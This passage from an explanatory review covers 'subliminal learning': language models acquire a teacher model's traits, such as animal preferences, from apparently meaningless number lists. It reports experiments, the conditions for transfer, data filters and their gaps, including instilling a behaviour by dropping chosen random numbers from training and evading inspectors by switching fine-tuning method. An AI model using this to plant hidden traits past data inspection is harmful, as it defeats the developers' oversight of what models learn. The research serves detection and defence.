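where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. Since the teacher's step made the trait stronger, a small step by the student also strengthens it or, at worst, leaves it unchanged.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Let its preference for cats be $w_1 + w_2$ and its output on a number task be $w_1 - 3w_2$, with both weights starting at 0. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises both weights to 0.1, which changes its number output to −0.2. Training a student only to output −0.2 moves its weights to −0.02 and 0.06. The student's preference for cats rises to 0.04, although its training did not involve cats.

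A second student's number output is $w_1 + w_2$ instead. Training it to output −0.2 lowers both weights to −0.1, and its preference for cats falls to −0.2. Training on the same number gave the two students opposite preferences because their number and cat outputs are related differently.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar guarantee by following the student's outputs instead of its weights. But *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem covers only the first training step. Real training takes thousands of steps, and the student could drift away from the teacher along the way.

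*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using the first ten. The student had the same starting weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still classified 55.28% of test digits correctly on average, where chance is about 10%.

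At each step, the researchers compared the direction that matched the extra outputs with the direction that improved digit recognition. The two agreed slightly on 78% of the steps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When the researchers removed the shared part from those steps, accuracy fell to 10.14%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well. The student had therefore learned to recognise digits because the two directions agreed slightly on most steps.

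### When the trait transfers

In language models, the trait seems to pass from teacher to student mainly as a direction in the hidden states. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured the average shift that an instruction such as "You love cats" caused in the teacher's hidden states. When they removed this shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, the students hardly acquired the trait. Students trained on numbers written with the shift in place developed a similar shift themselves, and undoing it removed more than half of their trait-related behaviour.

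Adding a trait's direction to an untrained model also helps to predict whether the trait will transfer. Blank and colleagues did this for 16 animals. The animals that the model then favoured were mostly the ones that students learned to prefer, with a correlation of 0.75. The directions for four animals had no effect when added, and none of those four preferences transferred.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the effect depends on low-rank adaptation. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues traced the peak at intermediate ranks to using the same learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. Full fine-tuning on 500,000 different lists also transferred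 it strongly, so low-rank adaptation makes the effect easier to produce but isn't necessary.

Repeating a small dataset was much less effective. After 40 passes through 10,000 lists, students with high-rank adapters still preferred cats less than those trained on 25,800 different lists twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that limiting training and varying the data discourage memorisation and favour simple changes. A general preference for cats may be a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorising each list.

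The student's preference can also depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves. During training, an opening instruction identified the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers when the test used the same instruction. With Qwen's usual instruction, the figure was at most 1%, below the original model's 8.9%. A test that uses a different prompt from training could therefore miss the preference.

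Results also vary between studies of the same model. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that students based on its 8-billion-weight version chose the target animal almost every time. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), instructing the teacher had a meaningful effect in only one of four models and failed for complex opinions such as "AI is superior to humans".

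### Does the student have to be the same model?

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models to test the condition of a shared starting point. They varied the initial weights and the order of the original training data, then fine-tuned students on numbers from biased teachers. As controls, they trained other students on numbers from unbiased models. The table shows how many students of biased teachers gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median increase among those students.

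| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the last result is well above chance, so the effect does not require a shared starting point, though in these models it is usually much weaker without one. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general ability to predict text, so they may exaggerate the risk in ordinary use.

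Other kinds of training data transfer traits between models more easily. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary questions. Even after filters remove every answer that appears to reveal the preference, a different model trained on the rest can still acquire it. Later investigators found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, and people and language models could often identify these traces. This case is closer to sentiment, because the evidence is in the meaning of the text.

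### Where is the trait in the data?

The number lists do contain a pattern. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then generated new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect. The signal can therefore lie in the numbers' frequencies, their order, or both, depending on the model.

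Someone with enough lists from a biased and an unbiased teacher could detect the difference in frequencies, but nothing in the lists connects that difference with cats. Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the connection was based on meaning, for example whether the teacher wrote more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights of a model before using it as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a meaningful connection, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, so the connection is probably an accident of the weights.

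An experiment without a teacher supports this. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained a small Llama model on uniformly random numbers. They estimated how each number would affect the model's tendency to name elephants, then excluded from the loss the 27% that would reduce it most. The share of answers naming elephants rose from 17% to 80%. The most effective numbers differed between models, even those trained by the same recipe from different random starts.

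Tense is different because "yesterday" and "walked" appear together in the text. Recurrent networks and transformers can both learn this connection, whatever their initial weights, because it helps them predict the same words. A preference for cats helps predict a list of numbers only if the student's weights connect the preference to the numbers in much the same way as the teacher's do.

### Inspecting and filtering training data

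Someone who wants to control what a model learns about sentiment can count the positive and negative reviews in the training text and remove some of them. This filtering may miss indirect evidence, just as shuffling failed to remove all information about word order. But the evidence is in the text, so a better filter can find it, and inspecting the text is useful for any model that will be trained on it.

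For subliminal traits, inspectors also need to know which model wrote the data and which model will learn from it. Using a student from an unrelated model family reduces the risk from number lists but does not eliminate it. Removing every mention of the trait is not enough either, especially if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for all possible next words. The text may then contain no animals even though the teacher still gives one animal a higher probability than the others. Tang and colleagues found that excluding animal names from the loss greatly reduced transfer in this kind of training, though some remained when teacher and student were the same model.

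Some researchers therefore use the student model to inspect the data. Hadley and Gultepe calculated how training on the data would shift the student's hidden states. When they had created the teacher's preference by adding a direction to its hidden states, the average shift correlated with that direction. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for identifying and blocking a transferred trait without specifying it in advance. The paper tests the method on only one model. The method also relies on the trait appearing consistently across tasks, so it might miss a trait that appears only after a particular trigger.

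The training method also matters, since Feng and colleagues got both 3% and 87% from the same lists. An inspector who tests the data by fully fine-tuning a student model could conclude that they are harmless. A developer could then train a low-rank adapter on the same data and produce a model with a preference for cats.
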